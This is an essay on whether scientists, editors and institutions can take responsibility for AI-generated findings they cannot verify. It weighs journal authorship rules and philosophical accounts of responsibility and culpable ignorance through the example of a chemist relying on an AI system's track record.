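# Taking responsibility for scientific claims one cannot verify

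## What it means to endorse a claim one cannot check

To endorse a scientific claim is to put one's name to it publicly, so that others can rely on it and hold the endorser responsible if it turns out to be wrong. Authors endorse claims when they sign a paper, editors when they accept one, and universities and companies when they announce a result as their own. Few of them have checked everything they endorse. A biologist signs a paper whose statistics a colleague ran, and an editor accepts a long proof because two referees vouched for it. AI systems now produce many findings, and people are endorsing some that they cannot check and a few that they cannot understand at all.

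In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released hundreds of papers on long-standing mathematical problems with an AI system as their only listed author. Several researchers could not understand many of the proofs, according to Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে*, a Bengali newspaper article drawing on a report in *Science*. When Scientific American asked about OpenAI's work on the soficity problem, a question in group theory, a spokesperson replied, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results". Two researchers named Ananth and Sahai used much the same phrase about a paper of their own. Scientific American reported that a model had produced the construction and the main proof ideas, and that the two of them refined and verified the work and took responsibility for its claims. In their case, we know that two named people had gone through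 the proof, but a company's spokesperson can use the same phrase whether or not the people they speak for have done so.

### Endorsing, verifying, understanding and relying

Endorsing is a public act, so privately believing that a paper is right doesn't count, however firm the belief. American Scientist (2024) describes responsible authorship as less about writing the text than about "authorizing the paper as a fair representation of the evidence supporting its findings". A person's name in a paper can amount to an endorsement even if they aren't listed as an author, which is why medical journals ask for written permission from everyone the authors thank.

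Verifying a claim means checking its grounds oneself, by working through the derivation, rerunning the analysis, or repeating the measurement. Looking up how often a source has been right can give excellent evidence about the source, but it leaves the grounds of the particular claim unexamined.

A person understands a claim if they can explain how its grounds are meant to support it. They rely on the claim when they act as if it were true, for instance by building the next experiment on it.

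Any of the four can occur without the other three. A head of department signs a junior colleague's paper unread and would never base an experiment of his own on it. An anonymous referee reruns a calculation and finds no error, but does not understand why the answer comes out as it does and never thinks about it again. A historian of chemistry can explain how phlogiston was supposed to account for burning, though she has repeated none of the experiments and does not believe the theory. An engineer sizes a boiler from printed steam tables that he did not measure, could not derive and has not signed.

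*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) addresses the gap between verifying a result and understanding it. Replication can show that a result is robust. Formal verification, in which a program checks a proof written in a formal language, can show that a statement follows, provided that the formal version is taken as given and the checking program is trustworthy. Neither explains why the result holds. If AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, the share of verified findings that somebody understands will fall. The paper proposes that authors who report an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly uses separate entries for who or what did the work, whether a human verified it, how the authors present it and who bears responsibility.

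### A chemist with a record of 70 in 100

Suppose a chemist signs a paper whose central claim came from an AI system. She designed the study, wrote much of the text and stands by her own measurements. But the claim rests on a derivation she cannot follow, and no experiment she could run before publication would settle it. She has only the system's record to go on: 70 of its 100 earlier comparable findings have held up.

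That record is evidence, and if the new finding resembles the earlier hundred and she knows nothing else that bears on it, 70% is a sensible degree of confidence. The figure is slightly uncertain, since a run of 100 cases is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 60% to 80%. Whether the cases are comparable is even less certain. If the new problem is harder than the old ones, or if someone sorted the hundred generously, 70% is too high. The record also doesn't show whether this particular finding belongs with the 70 or the 30.

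She cannot explain why the claim is true, but if asked why she trusted the system, she can give a figure, say where it came from and defend it.

### Four ways of being unable to check

"She cannot verify it" can describe at least four situations.

- The endorser lacks the time. Editors of mathematics journals are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, Scientific American reports. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) has a humbler example: ten minutes of AI-assisted literature search returns 10 to 50 references, and all the reading is still to do. The endorser could check any one of these items, just not the pile.
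- The endorser lacks the expertise. The philosopher Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points to co-authors who know data analysis and may not have much understanding of the hypothesis their paper explores. Somebody else could do the checking, and the endorser could ask them.
- The endorser can check only the source's record. She has no usable access to the grounds, perhaps because the system reports a conclusion without its working, or because the working is in a form that neither she nor any colleague to hand can read. This is the chemist's situation.
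- No human could check at all, even with unlimited time and the best training. Levy notes that some sciences use models whose history of development is now beyond retrieval, so that nobody can responsibly answer for them. An AI system's derivation might be like that too, if it is long enough or strange enough.

What an endorser could have done instead depends on why they could not check the claim. An editor who was short of time chose to spend it elsewhere, and could have held the paper back. A co-author who did not know the statistics could have consulted a statistician. The chemist could have looked harder at the record, or at how closely her problem matches the old ones, or declined to sign. Where no human could check the claim, declining to endorse it may be the only alternative, unless a machine can check it.

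It is not always clear whether a claim can be checked, though. A specialist could in principle check a derivation that takes eleven years to read, but in practice nobody will read it. Large collaborations were an intermediate case even before AI systems contributed to them. Each part of a study has someone who can vouch for it but, as Levy says of much medical research, no one can verify the whole.

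### What journals require of the people who sign

Endorsing a claim one cannot check is a practical problem because signing a paper has a fixed meaning in much of science. That meaning comes mainly from two bodies. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issues recommendations on authorship for medical journals, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) sets ethical standards for academic publishing more widely.

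ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author has to meet every one:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. "Drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content";
3. "Final approval of the version to be published";
4. "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which ICMJE spells out as making sure that questions about "the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work" are "appropriately investigated and resolved".

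Authors should also be able to identify who is responsible for which part, and "should have confidence in the integrity of the contributions of their co-authors".

None of the four ICMJE criteria uses the words "verify" or "understand". Our chemist designed the study, drafted the text and approved the final version, though one could argue that she cannot review the central claim "critically" if she cannot follow it. The fourth criterion, accountability, appears to be a promise that if someone raises a question, she will see that it gets an answer. People disagree about whether she must be able to give that answer herself or need only arrange for somebody to look into it, and Levy sets out both readings.

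ICMJE's more recent wording on AI is harder for her to satisfy. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which makes humans responsible for "reviewing and ensuring the accuracy of any content generated with assistance of AI". The chemist can review the claim by reading it carefully, but she cannot ensure its accuracy when three in ten such findings fail. She also cannot shift responsibility to the system by citing it, because ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out AI-generated material as a primary source. It adds that authors who conceal their use of AI may in some circumstances face a charge of misconduct. Individual journals are taking the same position. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, written for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) stress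 that authors are responsible for verifying the accuracy of AI-generated content.

COPE's older and shorter position is that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (COPE, 2023). Human authors are "fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", including any parts an AI tool produced, and "are thus liable for any breach of publication ethics". The statement has spread well beyond medicine, and the American Mathematical Society has adopted it, according to the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In its updated retraction guidelines, COPE also tells journals to retract an article when there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research", as described in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

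Both bodies' reasoning seems to have the same gap. ICMJE, which states the reasoning more openly, says that chatbots cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy and "Therefore, humans are responsible". But the conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. If a machine cannot bear responsibility, it may be that nobody does, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Ruling that out takes a further premise, for example that whoever chooses to publish a claim takes on responsibility for it by publishing. That premise may well be right, but it is more or less what is at issue when the person publishing cannot check the claim.

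### Two questions about the signature

The first question is whether the chemist is really responsible for the claim. The second is whether her signature gives readers a reason to believe it.

Whether a signer is responsible for a claim and whether her signature is evidence for it are separate questions, though people tend to treat them as one because a responsible person's word is often worth more. Suppose a chemist accepts every penalty for being wrong but would sign any claim the system gave her. She may be fully responsible, but a reader who knows that 70 in 100 of the system's claims hold up learns nothing more from her signature, because she would have signed whether the claim was true or false. Now suppose she rejects findings that seem wrong to her, though she can't say why, and 85 in 100 of the ones she signs hold up. Her signature now gives readers some evidence, even if nobody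 can be responsible for a claim they cannot explain.

American Scientist contrasts science with legislation. The proper authority's say-so both creates a law and justifies it, but it cannot justify a scientific conclusion. So if a signature helps support a scientific claim, it must do so as evidence, by being more likely to appear on true claims than on false ones.

As for the first question, two answers dominate the discussion. (Philosophers separate several senses of "responsible", to do with what an act reveals about a person, what reasons she owes and what blame she is open to, so the answers may not collide as squarely as they seem to.)

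On the substantive answer, signing commits a person to duties they can carry out without having verified the claim. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) says that people who use these agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. The chemist could do all three. The blog post *Responsibility* (2023) points out that errors have always reached authors from outside, through a faulty chip or a faulty theorem in somebody else's paper, and that the authors remain responsible. They have to take reasonable care beforehand and, if something goes wrong, admit it, correct the record and try not to repeat it. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), from a community of physicists, puts the principle more bluntly: "Machines cannot relieve humans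 of their responsibility." It also calls for researchers to retain the capacity to verify results, which the chemist has lost.

The other answer is that a signature like hers is only legal cover. It settles whom to blame, sanction or sue, and is otherwise a formality. According to Prothom Alo, David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, told *Science* that we cannot take moral responsibility for what we do not understand, and that results people cannot understand should not be published. *Research with AI Agents* states that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility", and that legal and moral responsibility must remain with humans. Together, these two statements imply that no one can bear responsibility for a finding that no human can check, whatever name is on the paper. On this view, the signer is responsible in name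 only, because she cannot explain, justify or correct the claim.

Some positions fall in between. In *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), Mirończuk holds that final approval is sufficient only if the contributor can also understand, justify and defend the claims. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) also ties accountability to understanding, but only to as much understanding as the assigned responsibility requires. It adds that ignorance does not necessarily excuse an organisation that was obliged to find out.

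A recent declaration by mathematicians says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not pass to automated systems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers objects, because he thinks the question of who is responsible could one day stop arising. In a passage quoted in *mathematics is not rational really*, he imagines an AI system that finds problems by itself, solves them, and has its solutions turned automatically into formal proofs, so that nobody seriously doubts them. Then "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". His argument depends on there being no serious doubt, so it doesn't cover the chemist, who is signing with a 30% chance that she is wrong.

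## Three senses of responsibility applied to the signer

The chemist is responsible for her paper's central claim in some senses but not in others. Philosophers have been distinguishing these senses for about sixty years and still disagree about how many there are. Most of their examples involve criminals, spouses and people with phobias, but the distinctions apply fairly well to a scientist who signs a paper.

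### Responsibility that comes with a position

In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain in which the word "responsible" keeps changing meaning, and he distinguished four senses of it. The book chapter *Hart on Responsibility* lists them as role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. The captain has role-responsibility for the ship because he is its captain. A storm can be causally responsible for a wreck. Liability-responsibility is exposure to punishment, damages or blame, and capacity-responsibility is having the mental abilities that make it sensible to hold somebody to account.

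Role-responsibility is distinct from the other senses because a position can confer it on someone who is responsible in no other way. Suppose a reader writes to a journal's new editor to say that a paper from 1998 contains invented data. Dealing with the letter is now her job. But she was still at school when the journal accepted the paper, so we can learn nothing about her from the acceptance, she has no reasons to give for it, and nobody should blame her for it. She could easily become blameworthy later if she ignored the letter. Neal Tognazzini's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* (2013) makes the general point that neglecting the duties of a role can make a person responsible in the other senses too.

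Holding such a position requires no particular understanding. In *Role Responsibility* (2016), the law professor Cane argues that in public institutions this kind of responsibility rests on authority and power rather than on physical or mental capacity. A minister answers for a department whose work he could not do himself. The ICMJE accountability criterion looks similar, at least if it only requires authors to see that questions get investigated. The chemist can do that for a derivation she cannot follow, but so could almost anyone the journal gave the job to.

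### Watson's two faces of responsibility

The remaining senses concern how a person is related to what she did. Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) replied to Susan Wolf, who had argued that tracing a bad act to someone's "real self" gives only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson disagreed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts. In the sense called attributability, a person is responsible for an act that comes from her values, because it shows where she stands on things that matter, and people constantly judge each other on that. Watson accepted, however, that responsibility also includes accountability, because people make demands on each other and react badly when someone ignores them. As Levy summarises Watson in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005), someone is accountable for an act if it is fair to sanction them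 for it.

Watson's example of attributability is a colleague who fails to return a book. We can criticize him for shoddy behavior without thinking he deserves any unpleasantness in return. Watson's harder example is a vicious criminal who suffered terrible abuse as a child. The cruelty is the man's own and expresses what he stands for. Yet many people hesitate to blame him, because they suspect that such a childhood would have ruined them as well. Watson explains this hesitation by saying that the crime is clearly attributable to the man, but his accountability for it is in doubt.

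Accountability seems to require more control than attributability does. Carlsson sets out the usual argument in *Shame and Attributability*. A person is blameworthy in the accountability sense only if she deserves to be a target of resentment or indignation. Being a target of those emotions is a form of suffering, and nobody deserves to suffer for something outside her control, so nobody is accountable for it either. Carlsson doubts that being a target always involves suffering, since we can resent people who never find out or don't care. He therefore bases the control requirement on guilt, which always hurts the person who feels it.

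No scientist controls whether a claim is true. One who does her own derivation does control how carefully she does it, though, and the chemist didn't even have that. What she controlled was which system to use, how hard to look into its record and whether to sign. (What she knew matters as well, since ignorance sometimes excuses.)

### Smith's condition, and Shoemaker's objections to it

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a test for whether an attitude is a person's own in the relevant way. The attitude must be judgment-sensitive, meaning that it would change in a rational person if she changed her mind about the reasons for it. Beliefs meet this test, since if I decide that I have no good reason to think the train leaves at six, I should stop thinking so. Hunger doesn't, because deciding that I have no reason to be hungry doesn't affect it and isn't supposed to.

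Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, builds on Scanlon's book, though she says her view may no longer deserve the name "Scanlonian" because Scanlon has since moved away from parts of it. She holds that a person is responsible for a thing if and only if it "bears a rational connection to the agent's evaluative judgments". An evaluative judgment is a person's view about what counts as a reason for what, which the person may never have put into words. The connection is rational when the thing reflects such a view, so that it makes sense to ask the person to justify it. I am not responsible for my height in this sense, because someone could ask me to explain why I am so short, perhaps by citing genetics, but could not sensibly ask me to justify it. Intentional actions meet the condition, as do most beliefs and emotions. Many failures to notice things also meet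 it, because what we overlook often reflects what we care about.

Smith adds two qualifications that matter for scientific papers. The demand for justification only has to make sense in principle, so a person can be answerable even if nobody is entitled to ask her and even if she no longer remembers her reasons. And a person who is answerable for something is at fault only if what she did also breaks some norm.

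Smith was defending this position against Shoemaker (2011), who holds that there are three distinct conceptions of responsibility, and that Scanlon's theory conflates attributability with answerability and neglects accountability. For Shoemaker, people are answerable if they are open to assessment for the reasons they take to justify their actions. They are accountable if they are open to sanction, which can be as mild as an expression of resentment, for flouting the demands that define a relationship. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins* links attributability to a person's character, answerability to her judgment and accountability to her regard for others.

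Shoemaker distinguishes attributability from answerability using cases where something reflects on a person although she could not be expected to justify it. In one, a serial killer's mother judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care reflects something deep about who she is, but Shoemaker thinks she has no reasons for it, so asking her to justify it would be pointless. In another, a man fears spiders while sincerely believing that they are harmless. He is irrational and cannot justify being irrational.

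Smith answers that the man is responsible for both his fear and his belief, and is irrational only in holding both. The mother's care probably rests on reasons too: the years she has spent with her son. A woman who gave the baby up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel the same. Smith admits that she cannot prove this and that trading examples won't settle it. Her better argument is that Shoemaker's attributability is too broad. If a trait only has to help explain someone's motives, then obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) qualifies. But if I call Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, and then learn that he has severe OCD, I take it back.

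Shoemaker and Smith argue about accountability using an imaginary couple, George and Martha. In one story, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and has hinted strongly at this, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable in the first story and accountable in the second, while Smith thinks he is answerable in both and has simply done something much worse in the second.

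### What the chemist can answer for

The signer can answer for her reliance on the system but not for the claim in her paper. If a reader asks why she trusted the system, she can cite its record of 70 successes in 100. The question of why the claim is true sounds similar, but to answer it she would have to take him through the derivation, which she can't do.

The signature meets Smith's condition and the derivation does not, because only the signature reflects the chemist's judgments about reasons. If she changed her mind about every disputed question in her field, the derivation would stay the same, since none of her views about chemistry went into it. If she changed her mind about the system's record, she would no longer want to sign. This test is rough, because Smith's connection is about justification and not just causation, but it points in the right direction.

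Shoemaker reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013) quotes him as saying that demands for justification are "constrained by the actual capacities of their targets". The chemist cannot justify the derivation, so there is no point in demanding that she do so, but she can justify her decision to rely on it.

| Sense | The claim and its derivation | Her decision to endorse it |
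|---|---|---|
| Attributability | No. The derivation expresses none of her values or commitments. | Yes. It shows how much evidence she thinks a signature needs. |
| Answerability | No. She has no reasons of her own to give for its steps. | Yes. She can give her reasons for trusting the system, and others can criticise them. |
| Accountability | No. She had no control over how well the system did the work. | Yes, if signing broke a demand that readers could fairly make of her. |
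| Role-responsibility | Yes, if an author's job includes getting questions about it investigated. | Yes. Approving the final version is part of an author's job. |

The attributability of her decision is easy to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to be angry with her. A colleague could think her credulous, or admirably careful, based on how she chose what to trust. Luvisotto argues in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* (2022) that philosophers writing about belief have concentrated on accountability and neglected this kind of appraisal.

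If the claim turns out to be false, what her critics can ask her to justify depends on how they describe what she did. Hubbs uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who pumps water into a house without knowing that somebody has poisoned it. We can ask him why he was pumping water, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify pumping poison, because he didn't know he was doing that. Similarly, the chemist didn't know that the claim was false, but she did know that it had a three in ten chance of being false. Her critics can ask her to justify publishing a claim with that chance of being false.

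### Is answering for the reliance enough?

Some would say that all this leaves her responsible in name only, because readers of a paper mostly want to know about the claim. Suppose a critic writes that the ninth step of the derivation uses an approximation that breaks down at high temperatures. The chemist cannot tell whether he is right, whether the error would affect the conclusion, or how to fix it. She can forward his letter to the AI system and forward the reply to him, but that takes no expertise. Her only argument for the claim is the record, which has nothing to do with the ninth step, so she can't explain why the claim is true except by referring to the system.

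But people can choose whom to trust well or badly, and she has to answer for how she chose. The critic can ask who decided which earlier findings were comparable, whether she looked into the 30 failures, whether any of them involved high temperatures, and why she thought 70% was good enough to publish on. These questions are about her own reasoning, and the receptionist could not answer them because she made no such judgment.

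Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes a basic kind of responsibility that the chemist plainly has, the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself as someone who acts for reasons, even bad ones. He contrasts this with explaining oneself away, as when a person says that the wind blew her sideways. The chemist gives an account of herself if she says "I signed because its record was good, and here is the record", but explains herself away if she says "I signed because the software put my name on it".

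A signer who never looked at the record is still answerable for the claim. Hubbs argues that someone can be answerable without having a justification to offer. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" has none, but he accepts that the question of why he stole applies to him, and others can still call on him to defend what he did or disavow it. An author can disavow a claim by withdrawing her name or asking for a retraction. She can do this without understanding the derivation, as long as someone can show her that it fails.

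The reply seems to succeed for the endorsement. The charge of nominal responsibility still looks correct for the claim itself, because she cannot learn what is wrong with the ninth step by choosing a source carefully. Careful choice does narrow the gap, since a chemist who has studied the failures can say something about this finding in particular, not just about the system's findings in general.

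Her answer may also support only a weaker statement than the one she signed. The system's record is a reason to say that the claim is probably true, but if the paper states flatly that it is true, she is answerable for that stronger statement. She could fix this by printing the system's record next to the claim.

Smith would hold the signer fully responsible for the decision to endorse, since on Smith's view moral responsibility is just answerability. For Shoemaker, the signer is answerable for that decision because she can answer for relying on the system, and whether she is also accountable depends on whether she flouted a demand. Levy uses Shoemaker's categories to ask whether readers can fairly demand that authors be able to defend what they sign. If they can, the signer has done wrong even though she can answer every question about the system's record. If they can demand only honesty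 and reasonable care, she may have done nothing wrong. Neither theory of responsibility can settle which demand is fair, because that depends on what scientists owe their readers.

### Where Shoemaker and Smith differ about signers

When the signer is an ordinary scientist, much of the disagreement between Shoemaker and Smith about accountability is over terminology. Suppose the chemist hid the system's record and wrote as if she had followed the derivation herself. Shoemaker would say that she is accountable, and Smith that she is answerable for breaking an obligation. Both would agree that her readers may resent what she did. Shoemaker thinks accountability requires capacities that answerability does not, which matters for the psychopaths he discusses, but the chemist presumably has those capacities.

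Smith and Shoemaker seem to disagree about a scientist who has forgotten his reasons. A theorist checks a derivation in 2019, signs the paper, moves into administration and by 2026 can no longer follow his own notes. For Smith, he is still answerable for having judged the derivation sound, provided it is reasonable to expect him to defend the reasons he had then. Shoemaker ties answerability to what the person "as he is" can do, so the theorist would apparently no longer be answerable. This is awkward for publishing, where questions often arrive years later. The book chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* also holds that a person's capacities at the time of the questioning matter, although it disagrees with Shoemaker about how answerability works in law and morality.

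Shoemaker, Smith and Hubbs would also disagree about an engineer who spent ten years building the AI system. He has studied the record and judges that 70% is not enough, but when a new finding appears he cannot help feeling sure of it. Shoemaker could treat this trust like the mother's care for her son, as something that reflects on the engineer but that he cannot be answerable for. Smith would suspect that the engineer's ten years of watching the system succeed are his reason for trusting it, which would make him answerable for the trust. If the trust really were like a phobia, she would say that he is not responsible for it in any sense. Hubbs would call him answerable as long as he can admit that the trust is unjustified.

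All of this concerns his feeling of certainty. Signing the paper is a decision, and Shoemaker and Smith could both ask him to justify it.

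## When not knowing excuses and when it does not

Suppose the chemist's claim turns out to be false after another laboratory has spent a year building on it, and she says in her defence that she didn't know. People who do harm unknowingly often deserve no blame. Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) includes the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee in the blameless belief that it is sugar. The chemist's case differs from Anne's because Anne thought the jar held sugar, whereas the chemist thought there was a 30% chance that she was publishing something false.

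The epistemic condition for moral responsibility is the requirement that a person knew, or should have known, what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things she may need to be aware of: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and what she could do instead. The chemist didn't know that the claim was false, but she knew that she was signing it without having checked it, that other people might build on it, and that she could have declined.

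The condition doesn't require knowledge in the strict sense. In an example from Gideon Rosen, a man who wants to poison his wife buys arsenic from a dealer notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real. The man believes it is, but without good reason, so he doesn't know it. He is no less guilty for that. Likewise, an author who signs a result he believes to be false isn't excused because his evidence against it was weak.

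### Tracing blame back to a knowing wrong

Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is the person's own fault. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes Ed, who walks through some woods without realising that they are private. Ed is to blame for not knowing, and therefore for trespassing, if the boundary had clear signs and he was careless about looking for them, but not if he watched for signs and somehow missed them. Rosen thinks that morality, like the law of negligence, requires only ordinary prudence, so Ed did not have to look up every property line at the municipal office beforehand.

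Michael Zimmerman (1997) and then Rosen (2003, 2004) turned this ordinary thought into an argument against most of the blame people assign. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. People cannot simply decide what to believe. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she earlier did or failed to do, such as throwing away the manual.
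3. She is to blame for that earlier failure only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if she is to blame for not knowing.
4. The search therefore goes back until it reaches something she did while believing that she shouldn't. If it never does, she is not to blame for any of it.

Holly Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, calls the earlier failure in step 2 a "benighting act". (She is not the Smith who argues with Shoemaker.) Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders the wrong type of blood because she forgot to double-check the patient's chart. She may be to blame if she knows that she forgets such things and asked nobody to remind her, but Rosen excuses her if nobody could have foreseen the lapse.

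Suppose a postdoc signs an AI system's false result because he thinks the system checks its own work. He thinks so because he skipped the documentation, and he skipped it because his colleagues told him nobody reads it. He never did anything he believed to be wrong, so on this argument he is blameless. Zimmerman himself calls the view "pretty radical", according to a book review reposted by Philosophy News. Rosen goes further, because he thinks we can never be confident that anyone acted against their own better judgment, and so can never be confident that anyone is to blame.

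### Vice, lack of concern and plain mistakes

FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, thinks that Rosen exaggerates how hard it is to tell whether wrongdoers knew they were doing wrong. People sometimes admit that they knew better, and sometimes hide what they are doing, which suggests that they knew. This evidence isn't conclusive. Eric Poehlman, who committed scientific fraud at the University of Vermont, told a court that altering data had come to seem right to him because people in his laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. As FitzPatrick concedes, Poehlman could have believed this and still hidden the alterations, knowing that others would disagree.

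FitzPatrick's main reply is that blame doesn't have to trace back to a knowing wrong. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his methods are acceptable and dismisses anyone who disagrees. Potter knows why beliefs need testing, and would never rely on a single source with a stake in the forecast to predict interest rates, but he doesn't test his moral beliefs. For FitzPatrick, ignorance is culpable if a person could reasonably have been expected to correct it and failed to because of a vice such as laziness, arrogance or overconfidence, even if they never saw it as a vice.

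If the postdoc would never use a reagent without checking its purity, he looks a lot like Potter. The philosopher Neil Levy objects to FitzPatrick that someone like Potter has no reason, from his own point of view, to listen to his critics, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. Levy may be right about Potter, but his objection is harder to accept for a scientist, whose training has given him plenty of reasons to check things.

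Harman disagrees with Rosen about moral ignorance in particular. Harman holds that a person who knows what she is doing to others can be to blame for it even if she sincerely thinks it is permissible and formed her moral views carefully. Blame depends on whether the act shows too little concern for the people it affects. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) gives the name attributionism to a related view, that ignorance is culpable whenever it is due to a lack of moral concern. On Harman's view, an author who knows that a claim is shaky is not excused by sincerely believing that other people are responsible for the years they waste on it.

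People can seem to be at fault without being vicious or uncaring. George Sher's example is a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she sorts out an argument at her children's school, and forgets about the dog for hours. Sher thinks she is to blame because she should and could have remembered, and because the lapse came from her own psychology. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke discusses Marie, an engineer who has to decide whether to close a bridge during a stress test. She is experienced and careful, but this time she misjudges extremely clear evidence that the test is dangerous. The bridge falls and kills a pedestrian. Clarke thinks the pedestrian's family can fittingly blame her, although she wasn't reckless and meant no harm.

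But Clarke considers only things that were easy for the person to do. Marie could have drawn the right conclusion from the evidence, whereas the chemist could not have found the error in the derivation. If the chemist made a mistake like Marie's, it was in reading the record. Perhaps she overlooked information she had that showed the new problem was plainly harder than the hundred old ones.

### The chemist knew that she did not know

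Unlike almost everyone else in these examples, the chemist was aware of her own ignorance. Harman's second poisoning case fits her better. Alice spoons something into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and it is cyanide. Alice is ignorant in that she doesn't believe it is cyanide, but she is to blame for going ahead, however she came to be ignorant. Rosen later accepted this about cases like Alice's.

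So the regress never starts for Alice, because her uncertainty was no excuse. Harman is drawing on the work of Alexander Guerrero, who appeals to a principle that people should hold back when they are unsure whether they will do harm. Ignoring that principle is usually called recklessness, which seems a better description than innocent ignorance for a chemist who signs an unqualified claim with 70% confidence in it.

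Recklessness means running an unjustified risk. Nothing Alice wanted could justify hers, but publishing an uncertain result can be worthwhile because other people can then test it. A 30% chance of error might be tolerable for the melting point of an obscure compound, but not for the safe dose of a drug. If the chemist printed the system's record beside the claim, her readers would be running the risk knowingly. Similarly, Alice would be much less like a poisoner if she had told Bob what might be in the cup and he had decided to drink it. Harman allows that someone may escape blame if she has no option she is sure is permissible, but the chemist had at least two such options, declining to sign and disclosing the record.

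Zimmerman thinks that blame requires a conscious belief at the time of acting, so on his view it would matter if the 30% never crossed the chemist's mind on the day she submitted the paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics reply that people could then escape blame simply by not thinking about what they were doing. The critics have the stronger argument, at least for a figure she had looked up and could have recalled in a second.

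A more serious difficulty is that the chemist may think signing is fine. Everyone in her field signs such papers, and she firmly believes that a 70% chance is good enough. She is then uncertain about the chemistry but not about the ethics. Zimmerman and Rosen hold that a mistaken moral belief excuses in the same way as a mistaken factual one, so the regress would start again. Harman would block it by denying that moral ignorance excuses. One could also doubt that the chemist is morally ignorant if she had read in the journal's instructions that authors must ensure the accuracy of AI-generated content.

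A second chemist also signs. She uses the same system, was impressed by a demonstration and is sure that the claim is true. Like Anne, she has a false belief and no doubts. On Rosen's argument, the more credulous chemist has the better excuse, which is an awkward result when people so readily accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. It is also a reason to prefer FitzPatrick's account, under which her excuse would depend on whether overconfidence or laziness kept her from looking at the record.

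### Wilful blindness

Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a patented deep fryer. The company had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to confirm that its product infringed no patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. The court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent. It held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The court held that recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, was not enough.

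The chemist seems to meet neither requirement. A 30% chance of being wrong is hardly a high probability, and she did not avoid finding out, because she had no way to do so. Suppose instead she suspects the claim is probably wrong, a colleague offers to test it before publication, and she asks him to wait until the journal has accepted the paper. She would then be guilty of wilful blindness. Thomas Aquinas called this affected ignorance, in which a person "wills not to know in order to have an excuse", and FitzPatrick thinks even Rosen would blame someone for it.

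The lawyer in the case gave his opinion that the fryer infringed no patents. He was wrong because his client had kept back the one fact that would have shown him where to look. An author can be in much the same position if a colleague or a company shows her only an AI system's successes.

### Not checking, and asserting without having checked

An endorser who could not verify a claim might be at fault for failing to check it or for asserting it unchecked, depending on why she could not check it.

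The journal editor who has more AI-written proofs than she can vet does nothing wrong by leaving most of them unread, because she can't be expected to spend more hours than she has. But when she accepts a proof, she tells readers that the journal has vetted it. If nobody has looked at it, she is at fault for accepting it, because she could have left it in the queue. She would also be at fault for not checking it if she had time to do so but accepted it unread because its authors were famous.

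For the co-author who doesn't know statistics, the fault is more likely to be a failure to ask. Relying on a competent statistician who has done the analysis is ordinary prudence, much like Ed's watching for signs. But if the only statistician left halfway through the project and the co-author never asked who had finished the analysis, his failure to ask was a benighting act, and he can't later excuse himself by saying he thought the analysis was sound. He is also the endorser most likely to be innocently ignorant, since he may have had no doubts and no reason to have any.

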